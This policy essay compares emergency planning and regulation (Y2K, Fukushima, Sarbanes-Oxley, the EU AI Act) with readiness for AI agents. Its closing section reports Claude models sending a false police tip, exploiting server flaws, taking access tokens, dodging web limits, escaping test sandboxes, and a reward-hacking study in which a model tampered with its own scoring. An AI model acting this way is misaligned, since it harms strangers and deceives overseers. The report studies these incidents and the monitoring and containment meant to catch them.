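Katharine Hammond, who directed the government's emergency planning office from 2016 to 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The government aimed instead to build general abilities and adapt them, and her office lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios. Hallett accepts that flu was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, so concentrating on it was not foolish. But the government had not built those general abilities either.

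A narrow plan is worth the risk only if the crisis it covers is likely enough. Suppose an attack would normally close a hospital's booking system for 10 days. With a month's work, staff could write a detailed plan for one kind of attack that would cut the closure to 2 days, saving 8, but would not help against any other kind. They could instead spend the month practicing how to restore backups and take bookings on paper, which would save 5 days in any attack. The detailed plan is better only if the chance that the next attack is of the expected kind is above 5/8, or about 63%. A pandemic planner may have good reason to be that confident about flu, but that confidence is harder to justify when predicting what AI agents will do in 2028.

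In March 2026, the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 strategy. Under the new strategy, officials are to draft a law with ready-made options for different kinds of disease, according to National Health Executive. In autumn 2025, thousands of people took part in Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic simulation the country has held. It too used a single disease, an invented virus from a fictional island, though ministers said in a statement reprinted by Parallel Parliament (2025) that the lessons would apply to other diseases. The government has promised a full report this winter, which should show whether it has become more willing to share bad news.

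### Plans written to reassure

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke uses the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure people but could never work. Organizations write them when they want to do something dangerous, or have to respond to a danger, but have little relevant experience and cannot admit that they may be unable to control it. The planners are not necessarily lying. They often compare the disaster to something familiar and plan for that instead, for example by treating the evacuation of a region around a damaged nuclear plant as ordinary rush-hour traffic.

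One of Clarke's main examples is oil spills in Alaska. The companies that shipped oil through Prince William Sound had a plan for cleaning up a very large spill, which helped persuade people that shipping was safe. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the barge that was supposed to carry the cleanup equipment was under repair and not loaded, and it took more than 12 hours to arrive. Nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a spill that size on open water, even with everything ready.

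Between 2008 and 2019, official British risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, received only internal documents from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. The 2011 flu strategy is a less clear case of inadequate planning, since it might have helped in a flu pandemic.

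Clarke studied plans that failed or obviously could not work, so the book cannot show how many plans are fantasies. But it suggests why an organization might keep a bad plan, since the document itself may satisfy regulators and customers. That possibility matters for AI developers' published safety frameworks as well as for hospital plans. For example, our hospital might promise in its plan to restore the booking system within four hours, though no engineer has ever timed a restoration. The plan would look fine to an inspector, and the director might approve a riskier use of AI agents because of it.

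### The year 2000 problem

The best-known success of advance planning is probably the response to the year 2000 problem. Programs that stored years as two digits would treat 2000 as 1900. In 2000, a hospital program that subtracted a birth year of 60 from 00 would calculate a 40-year-old patient's age as −60.

In 1997, GAO gave federal agencies a five-stage guide to fixing the Year 2000 computer problem. Managers first had to learn about the problem and take responsibility for it. Staff then listed their systems, ranked them by importance, and decided which to repair, replace or retire. After that they made the changes, tested them and put the new versions into use. Agencies also prepared ways to keep working if a system failed anyway. They reported their progress every quarter, and a congressman graded them publicly.

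Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, but some failures were serious. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, a program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and so misjudged their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. More than 150 women received wrong results before staff discovered the fault months later. The case shows that the danger was real and that one missed program could do serious harm without crashing.

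People still disagree about whether the spending on Y2K repairs, estimated at $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, was necessary. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries that did much less, such as Italy and South Korea, and small businesses that did much less also had few serious problems. They think most organizations could have waited for minor programs to fail and fixed them then. Defenders reply that those countries relied less on old computer systems and could use repaired software that others had already paid for.

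The light damage in less-prepared countries is good evidence that the world spent too much on unimportant systems. It is much weaker evidence of overspending on banks, power companies and air traffic control, where testers found faults before the deadline and a single failure could have been very expensive. A fair comparison would need similar organizations with similar software that spent different amounts, and nobody seems to have recorded enough data to make one.

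The year 2000 effort was also easier than preparing for AI agents. Programmers knew the deadline and what kind of mistake to look for, and fixing some of the mistakes did not change the others, whereas attackers look for whatever the defenders missed. Our hospital can copy the inventory, ranking and testing, but it would have to repeat them as its systems and the attackers' tools changed.

### What useful plans have in common

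The best-supported feature of a useful plan is that the people and equipment it relies on exist. Contact tracers were missing in Britain, the barge was not ready in Alaska, and Equifax could not follow its own 48-hour rule because it had no complete list of its software. The year 2000 effort began with such lists. These are individual cases, and investigators chose most of them because something had gone wrong, but they all support the same conclusion. The hospital can check this with little effort by asking someone to find the backup and restore it.

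The evidence for naming a responsible person is more indirect. *The Role of Information or The Information from Roles?* (2021) combined 60 studies of budgeting and performance measurement. It found that planning processes were linked to better work by managers, partly because the managers had a clearer idea of their roles. The studies did not cover emergencies, but the confusion over who should lead the NHS's response to WannaCry suggests that clear roles matter there too. The named person also needs the authority to act and a deputy for when they are unavailable.

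The evidence that rehearsal helps is mixed. Exercise Cygnus shows that practice can reveal a serious weakness, and WannaCry, which hit the NHS before it had tested its plan, shows what can happen without practice. But Cygnus also shows that officials can leave a known weakness unfixed, and the international data do not clearly link exercises to fewer deaths. An exercise probably helps only if someone has to fix the weaknesses it reveals by a set date and report back. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for a national exercise at least every three years, with published findings. A hospital preparing for AI agents would need to practice more often, because agents took only eight months to go from first finishing AISI's weakly defended test network to beating its hardened one.

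A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that starts an action without another debate. Of these features, it has the weakest evidence, because none of the studies measured it separately. The argument for it is mostly common sense. A night manager who already knows when to take the booking page offline will act sooner than one who has to wake the director. Jang and colleagues found that countries with better early detection had fewer excess deaths in 2021. This is some indirect support, since a trigger depends on somebody noticing that the condition has been met.

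A badly chosen trigger could also slow people down. If our hospital had agreed to act only when CISA added a flaw to its catalog, it would have started work on October's PHP flaws six days after the alarm. It might do better to act when a working exploit exists for software on any of its public servers and engineers cannot install a patch within 12 hours. Staff could test both rules on last year's security alerts and count how often each would have led them to close the booking page unnecessarily or leave it open too long.

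## Whether rules arrive in time and stopgaps get replaced

A hospital can rewrite its own plan for AI agents in a week, but only lawmakers can change the laws that govern its suppliers. Supporters of hardening expect comprehensive laws to arrive too late to help, while supporters of strategy worry that quick measures remove the pressure for anything better. Four cases bear on both claims: the European Union's AI Act, American nuclear regulation after the Fukushima accident, US presidents' orders on AI, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after a run of accounting scandals.

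### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI and places detailed duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Parliament and national governments added one during negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over the next three years.

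Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk duties by following harmonized standards, which are technical instructions from European standards bodies. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

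In November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets fixed dates instead. Its two main reasons for delaying the duties are that the standards were late and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. European Parliament Research gives May 29 as the date of adoption, but Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that national governments gave their final approval on June 29. The regulation is dated July 8. It took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

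| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as sorting emergency patients | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
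| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

If our hospital were in the EU, the duties would apply to its triage software in a year and to an AI system inside a scanner eight months after that. Its booking agent would probably not count as high-risk. The amendment also confirms an exception for older products. If a manufacturer lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new scanner in 2029 that does not meet any of these duties.

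The fixed dates have an advantage over the Commission's idea of a floating date, which would have given some of the companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly. But fixed dates don't guarantee that the standards will be finished on time, and the standards bodies now have a year to complete work that was first due in April 2025. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gained time. Raposo thinks the real problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay doesn't fix. People who think the Act demands too little could object to the delay just as strongly.

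### Enforcement and the research exemption

The part of the Act that matters most for AI agents did start on time. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. When national authorities ask the office to act on one of these systems, it has four months to say whether it will. The amendment directs the Commission to give the office enough permanent expert staff, but leaves funding to the normal budget process.

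An early test of these powers concerns agents that escaped test environments at Anthropic and OpenAI and broke into other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act does not cover such agent tests.

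Their argument rests on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of AI systems or models before a company puts them on the market or into service. If a developer was testing an unreleased model, the exclusion seems to apply. But the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server is acting in the real world, but nobody intended it to leave the laboratory, so the test may not fit that definition. The developer would have a weaker case if the model was already on sale during the test, since the exclusion ends at release. Separately, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

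No court has ruled on any of this. If the lawyers are right, the Commission would have strong powers over released models but little power over what developers do internally with their newest models, where this kind of incident is likely to happen first. Legislators wrote the exemption to protect research laboratories, and they wrote most of it before any AI agent was able to break out of one.

### What American regulators did after Fukushima

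On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami more than 14 meters high knocked out most of the power at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three reactors melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a task force of senior staff to identify lessons for American plants. The task force reported on July 12 and made 12 recommendations.

The task force's first recommendation was a new regulatory framework. American plants had to withstand a list of accidents called the design basis. For anything worse, regulators had added rules one at a time and left other precautions to the industry. Public Citizen's *NRC's Task Force Recommends Changes to Reactor Safety Requirements* reports that the task force called the result a "patchwork" and wanted a "logical, systematic and coherent" replacement. Most of the other recommendations called for specific improvements, such as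 better ways to cool a reactor without power. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, wanted decisions on all 12 recommendations within 90 days and the changes in place by 2016, according to ENR's *NRC Task Force Recommends Regulatory Overhaul for U.S. Nuclear Powerplants After Fukushima*.

The urgent improvements went fairly well. On March 12, 2012, a year and a day after the accident, the NRC ordered every plant to prepare to keep its fuel cool indefinitely without its permanently installed AC power, and to install reliable water-level gauges in its used-fuel pools. A third order covered vents at some older reactors. Turning the first two orders into a permanent rule took much longer. The NRC proposed the rule in November 2015 and approved it 3–2 in January 2019, as POWER Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reports. It took effect in September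 2019, seven and a half years after the orders.

By then the rule changed little at the plants, because they had already done most of the work under the orders. NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) estimates the extra cost at about $110,000 per site. The two commissioners who voted against the rule objected that the majority had weakened it by removing a requirement to protect the emergency equipment against newly calculated flood and earthquake risks. In 2015 the NRC had already decided to leave plans for a core meltdown voluntary. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Rejects Recommendation to Require Nuclear Plant Owners to Establish Plans* (2015) criticized that decision because inspectors could not cite a plant for a bad plan.

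The new framework never came. In August 2011 the commissioners told staff to handle it separately from the other recommendations and report within 18 months. The American Nuclear Society noted that the NRC took up the task force's first recommendation last, because the commissioners had prioritized the most vital work. The staff submitted their paper in December 2013, almost ten months after the original deadline. It proposed three modest changes, including a new name for rules on accidents outside the design basis and a guide to writing them.

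The staff argued in NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff Recommendation for the Disposition of Recommendation 1* (2013) that the full overhaul would not make plants substantively safer and "could divert resources away from other, more effective activities". They said this was "especially true" because the urgent improvements were already reducing the risk.

The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2014) shows that the five commissioners disagreed about this. Kristine Svinicki voted against all three changes, partly because the staff already had so much urgent work. George Apostolakis said that the proposals "do not come close" to what the task force had envisioned, and wanted regulators to search systematically for dangers at each plant. Allison Macfarlane, who had succeeded Jaczko as chairman, worried that the weaknesses the task force had found in the rules for existing plants would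 remain.

The NRC closed the recommendation in May 2014 and sent two of the three modest changes back for consideration in another long-term project. In December 2015, NRC staff recommended keeping the existing framework and dropped the new category of accidents. By the accident's fifth anniversary, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Five Years Later, NRC Has Made Only Limited Progress* was describing the overhaul as rejected.

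The NRC has now begun a broad rewrite of its rules for a different reason. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal from July 2026. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) described changes that would apply to existing and new plants. These changes follow a presidential order to modernize the rules, and the NRC wants them to remove outdated requirements and help companies build reactors efficiently. When regulators turn down a reform, someone else may carry it out later with different aims.

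### US orders on AI

A president can issue an executive order in a day, without waiting for Congress, but agencies then have to carry it out. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked how well agencies had carried out two orders, from February 2019 and December 2020, and a 2020 law on AI in government. Using public information, they could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements in the orders and the law.

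They also looked at the 2020 order's simple requirement that agencies publish a list of the ways they used AI. Nearly half of the agencies, including some known to use machine learning, had published nothing. Agencies may have done some of this work without telling anyone, so the true completion rate could be higher than 40%, but a list is no use to the public if people cannot find it.

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 went better. It gave more than 50 federal bodies about 150 tasks, most of them with deadlines. A year later, the White House said that agencies had completed every task due so far, more than 100, on time. The administration was assessing its own work, but GAO checked 13 management and staffing requirements due by March 2024 and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them.

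The 2023 order probably did better because its tasks had dates and the White House followed them closely. But the comparison with the earlier orders is not quite fair, since Lawrence and colleagues accepted only what they could verify in public. Many of the tasks were also to write a report or a guideline, which an agency can finish on time without making any AI system safer.

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the order, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it. The proposed reporting rule for AI developers, which Winter and Bullock want to revive, was never finalized. Other parts survived in a new form. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced Biden's instructions on federal use of AI, but agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of their AI uses and take minimum precautions with the riskiest ones. The lists also had a firmer basis than an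 executive order, because Congress had written them into law in December 2022. A future president could revoke Executive Order 14409 just as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

### A law passed in eight months

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts, and the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud the following June. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within weeks, by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate, and President Bush signed it on July 30, 2002. The act created a regulator for auditors, banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Section 404 required companies to assess their own financial controls, and their auditors to check the assessment.

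In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005), a law professor at Yale, compared several of the law's main requirements with the research available in 2002. Most studies, for example, had found no link between an auditor's other paid work for a client and worse audits. Romano concluded that Congress, frightened by the scandals and an approaching election, had passed old proposals that campaigners had ready, with little debate about whether they would work. Romano proposed making these requirements optional.

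Prentice and Spence (2007) replied in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance* that Romano had read the research too selectively. The costs were certainly higher than officials expected. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first estimated that a company's own work under Section 404 would cost about $91,000 a year on average. In a later survey, 217 mostly large companies reported an average first-year cost of more than $4 million, including audit fees. Differences in the companies and costs covered explain only part of the gap.

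Regulators and Congress then corrected the law in several steps. In 2007 the new audit regulator replaced its standard for checking financial controls with a simpler one that concentrated on the largest risks. The SEC repeatedly postponed the auditor's check for small companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. In 2012 Congress also exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years.

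*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan 2014) reviewed more than 120 papers and found that the law had survived almost intact and that its costs had fallen, partly because of these corrections. Small companies had borne the highest costs relative to their size. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, but the evidence that the law had caused this was weak, and the review could not determine whether the law's benefits exceeded its costs. These findings are less critical of the law than Romano's, but they do not show that Romano was wrong about how Congress made it.

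Some of the best evidence on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act exists only because the SEC delayed Section 404 for companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below that line. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as the law intended, but compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall. A government that introduces a rule in stages can learn by comparing those who must follow it with those who don't have to yet, but it has to collect the data before the second group joins.

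### The histories compared

| Measure | Time taken | Completed | Corrected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 45 months from proposal to first duties; 79 to first high-risk duties if they start on time | Bans and general-purpose duties in force; one standard published by October 2026 | High-risk duties postponed by 12 to 16 months; new bans added |
| Post-Fukushima safety orders | 12 months from the accident | Largely carried out before 2019 | Permanent rule after another seven and a half years |
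| Post-Fukushima framework | Never adopted | NRC closed the recommendation in 2014 | Different overhaul proposed in 2026 |
| US AI orders and law, 2019–20 | No single event prompted them | Fewer than 40% of 45 requirements verifiable | Lists of AI uses written into law in 2022 |
| US AI order, 2023 | 11 months from the release of ChatGPT | More than 100 tasks in a year, by the White House's count | Revoked in 2025; some duties reissued |
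| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 8 months from Enron's bankruptcy | Nearly all, but small companies never had the auditor's check | Simpler audit standard in 2007; exemptions in 2010 and 2012 |

The times in the table do not all start from the same kind of event. The AI Act's time starts from its proposal because no single disaster led to the Act. Proposals usually come well after people notice a problem, so the Act would look even slower if it were measured like the others.

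### Whether stopgaps displace reform

The NRC's history fits the claim well. The staff wrote explicitly that the urgent fixes had weakened the case for a new framework, and Svinicki thought the staff were too busy with urgent work to take on the reform as well. This resembles the capability trap, except that the NRC's managers could see they were trading reform for urgent work, and some openly chose to.

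They may have been right to choose it. If portable pumps and generators remove most of the danger from a loss of power, a new framework prevents fewer accidents than it would have before. Similarly, a hospital could reasonably cancel a plan to replace a server after finding a cheap way to isolate it. But Apostolakis also wanted the framework to uncover dangers that nobody had thought of, and better pumps reduce those only by luck.

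Other explanations fit the facts too. In 2011, before the NRC had ordered any urgent fixes, the commissioners had already put the framework last. Svinicki thought the existing system had worked well and would probably have voted against a new one in any case.

Japan also ordered emergency measures at its nuclear plants in 2011, but it had a new regulator by September 2012 and new safety standards by July 2013. Reactors that had shut down could not restart until they met the standards, so the power companies had a strong reason to want the new system finished. American plants kept running throughout. Japan had also just suffered the accident, and public anger alone might have forced reform. Still, the case shows that urgent fixes need not prevent a larger reform, at least while something valuable depends on finishing it.

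The EU's history weakens the claim further. Its high-risk duties were delayed because the standards were not ready, even though no stopgap had taken their place. Large reforms tend to be delayed even without urgent orders, so the nuclear case alone does not show that the orders caused the delay.

A larger sample gives some idea of how often stopgaps stay in place. US agencies can skip the usual public consultation when they need a rule quickly, and many then ask for comments after the rule is in force. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) covers 123 major rules that agencies issued from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal. Agencies asked for comments on 77 of them, but in 26 of those cases, about a third, they did not issue a follow-up rule or otherwise respond. When they did respond, they often improved the rule. The missing responses are a real problem, but agencies did respond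 in most cases, and some of the 26 rules may have needed no change.

### Whether comprehensive rules come too late

Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, a broad law, in eight months. The EU took about the same time to propose and adopt the amendment that postponed its high-risk duties. Legislatures can evidently act quickly when a scandal or a deadline forces them to. But the technical work of putting a law into practice takes years, including writing standards, hiring inspectors and deciding what a company has to do on a particular day. Large companies did not have to comply with Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley until more than two years after President Bush signed the law.

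Romano's account also shows a drawback of acting fast, since a legislature in a hurry uses whatever text is at hand. Watney therefore wants supporters of AI safety to draft laws in advance, and the history suggests that this will work. But Congress used old ideas in 2002 partly because they were available, and an available proposal may not be a good one. Anyone who drafts a law for the next AI crisis would do well to have critics test it beforehand.

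The high-risk duties look late. At the doubling rate that AISI estimated in February, the length of security tasks that AI can complete would grow more than tenfold during the 16-month postponement alone. But the duties mostly concern things a hospital will still need in 2028, such as accurate data, record keeping and human oversight. A law that named particular models or dangers would have aged much worse.

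The long negotiations even helped in one respect. If legislators had passed the Commission's 2021 proposal within a year, the Act would have had no chapter on general-purpose models, and the Commission would lack the powers it may now use against Anthropic and OpenAI. The chapter became enforceable at about the time agents became dangerous, though that was partly luck. The dispute over research testing may leave a gap in the chapter.

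Only some parts of a comprehensive law therefore arrive too late. The simple prohibitions and the duties that needed no technical standards started on schedule. The new ban on sexual images took effect about four months after the amendment did, though legislators had to define carefully which images it covers. The Act set separate dates for its parts, so they did not all have to wait for the slowest.

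### How the choice of cases affects the answer

Four histories cannot show how often stopgaps last or laws arrive late. People study Fukushima and Enron because something terrible happened, while quiet rule changes that went smoothly rarely get a history. Fear may have made the responses to Fukushima and Enron faster than usual, and some of the work may have gone unfinished because that fear faded and the public lost interest.

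Counting lost reforms creates a subtler bias against stopgaps. Researchers can trace what happened to the NRC's framework because a task force proposed it in writing. If an agency had acted so slowly that nobody proposed a framework, researchers would have no lost reform to count. An agency that makes urgent fixes and ambitious proposals together can therefore look worse than one that does neither.

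Different examples would have suggested different conclusions. The EU's data protection law took more than four years from proposal to adoption in 2016, but it did not depend on a set of technical standards, and it applied to everyone on the planned date in May 2018. If it replaced the AI Act as an example, comprehensive rules would look slow but dependable. A 2008 American law required railroads to install automatic braking by the end of 2015, and they finished in December 2020. Adding that law would make long delays look normal.

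Even whether a law counts as a stopgap is open to argument. Sarbanes-Oxley sounds like one because it was a hurried reaction to a crisis, but it was also a permanent law that rebuilt the oversight of auditors. People on either side could classify it to support their own argument.

A fairer test would list every emergency measure that several regulators adopted in a given year, such as 2010, and follow each for ten years without knowing the outcomes in advance. GAO's sample of 123 rules comes closest to this, but GAO was studying how agencies respond to comments and did not examine whether a larger reform was pending when each rule was issued.

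### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. A review clause leaves the rule in force but requires somebody to examine it by a set date. Romano (2012) recommended both in *Regulating in the Dark*, arguing that any major financial law passed in a crisis should expire unless Congress reviews it after a few years, when people are calmer and know more.

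Expiry dates had uneven results in the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 permanent in March 2006. It renewed the other two several times, one of which allowed the secret collection of business records. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed that the government was using that power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The power was due to expire again in June 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection that month as part of a new law. The expiry dates had achieved little for years, but they became useful when legislators had new information and a vote they could not avoid.

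An expiry date can also remove a rule that almost everyone wants. A 2015 US law protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks with the government and each other. It had wide support, but Congress let it lapse on September 30, 2025, during a dispute over the federal budget, and revived it only six weeks later. A similar lapse could leave a country without a rule it needs during an attack by AI agents.

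Reviews are safer but easier to treat as a formality. GAO's *Reexamining Regulations* (2007) studied nine US agencies that carried out more than 1,300 reviews of existing rules between 2001 and 2006. Voluntary reviews led to changes more often than compulsory ones, most of which ended with no change. This does not prove that compulsory reviews are useless, because agencies choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty, while compulsory reviews also cover rules that work well.

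Texas has tried to get the advantages of both. State agencies there expire about every 12 years unless the legislature renews them, and a permanent commission reviews each one beforehand. Since 1977 the state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or moved about 50 more. Most claims about how much money this has saved come from the commission itself. But the commission has its own regular staff to do these reviews, and the agencies in GAO's study often did not.

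The AI Act relies on reviews. The Commission must review the list of banned uses every year, and the 2026 amendment cites that duty when it explains the ban on sexual images. The high-risk duties, however, were postponed because companies were about to face a deadline they had no agreed way to meet.

The right clause for a stopgap depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a government has ten interim safety rules. Five are useful and each prevent 10 points of harm a year, while the other five have no benefit and each do 2 points of harm. Keeping all ten is worth 50 − 10 = 40 points a year. If expiry dates removed all five useless rules but also one useful rule by accident, the remaining four would also be worth 40 points, so the accident would cancel the whole benefit of the cleanup. If each useless rule did 8 points of harm instead, keeping all ten would be worth only 10 points,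 and the expiry dates would add 30 points a year despite the accident.

By that reasoning, a cheap protective measure, such as a second login check, should have a review date but stay in force until someone decides otherwise. An expensive or intrusive one, such as an emergency power to shut down private AI systems, should expire. Our hospital might place a one-year ban on its agents changing medical records and keep the ban in force until the board votes on it. It could also name the doctor and the engineer who must bring the evidence to that vote, and refuse to buy more agents until then. The last condition, borrowed from Japan's treatment of its reactors, gives the people who want more agents a reason to make sure the review happens.

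## AI developers' safety programs

AI developers can change within days how they test and release their agents, without waiting for a legislature. They also meet new dangers first because they run new models before anyone else. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both made urgent repairs and followed plans they had written earlier. Urgent repairs and advance planning should both be more likely to work at these companies than at other institutions.

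### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police during an automated test on the live internet. The model was supposed to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote in the form that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms.

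The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police center that vets tips. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this case and others on October 9. Claude models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web access. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used it to copy the script's own code,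 and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. In another, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying while helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. The company says the cases it has found did little real harm. That seems fair, but Anthropic took ten weeks to notice a false witness statement by Claude, so there may be other cases it has not found.

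As an immediate fix, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report during testing. This test is weak because the people who built the tools already knew the cases.

The internet ban is temporary, and the condition for ending it is sensible, but the ban has no end date and Anthropic alone decides when the condition is met. The ban also covers only evaluations, not ordinary internal work such as the statistics project. Anthropic is still moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

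### What Anthropic's earlier plan missed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort to harden its systems that began in early April. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The work included reducing the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and setting computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

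This effort combined what both camps want, because engineers made familiar repairs immediately and managers had set a priority and an end state. But it did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations. In the incidents Anthropic reported on July 30, an outside test environment had internet access by mistake, and models that had been told they were offline got into real computer systems. Anthropic concluded that it had relied mostly on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

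A list of every place where an agent could reach the live internet would have included the web-page test, and somebody could then have asked what the model might do to strangers. A longer list of forbidden actions would have been less reliable, because Anthropic already had such a list and its writers did not think of tip forms. A rule that allowed the model only to read pages, and to fill in forms on copies of websites, would have prevented the false tip even if nobody had foreseen it, but would have made the test somewhat less realistic.

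Better planning could also have shortened the 72 days. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterward. Sampling is a reasonable way to find repeated misbehavior but a poor way to find a single serious act. Suppose a company checks a random 5% of its test runs. If a model misbehaves in 20 runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it misbehaves in one run, the chance is 5%.

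After the July incidents, Anthropic used automated monitors to search recent transcripts from evaluations of models it had not yet released. It looked for models that had escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments) or exploited mistakes in the setup. Haiku 4.5 was already on the market, and it had not escaped, since the test gave it internet access. The search was quick and sensible, but Anthropic designed it to find repeats of the July incidents.

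### A month without changes to training

Anthropic also faced something like the capability trap when training its models. A model learns partly by attempting practice tasks, called environments, that a program scores. If the scoring is faulty, the model can learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model that earns points when software passes its tests might delete the tests instead of fixing the software.

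By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. They put the flagged environments back into use only after fixing them.

To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. This suggests that fixing environments can prevent some of the behavior that sandboxes and monitors would otherwise have to stop. However, a model trained on so many flawed tasks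 is an extreme case, so the experiment does not show how much harm a 10% share of flawed tasks would do.

The freeze is close to what Repenning and Sterman recommend, since Anthropic temporarily gave up some output to improve how it worked. A developer that stops changing its training tasks mainly loses time to competitors, whereas a hospital that stopped patching for a month would expose its patients to attackers. The developer therefore has less reason to postpone this kind of improvement.

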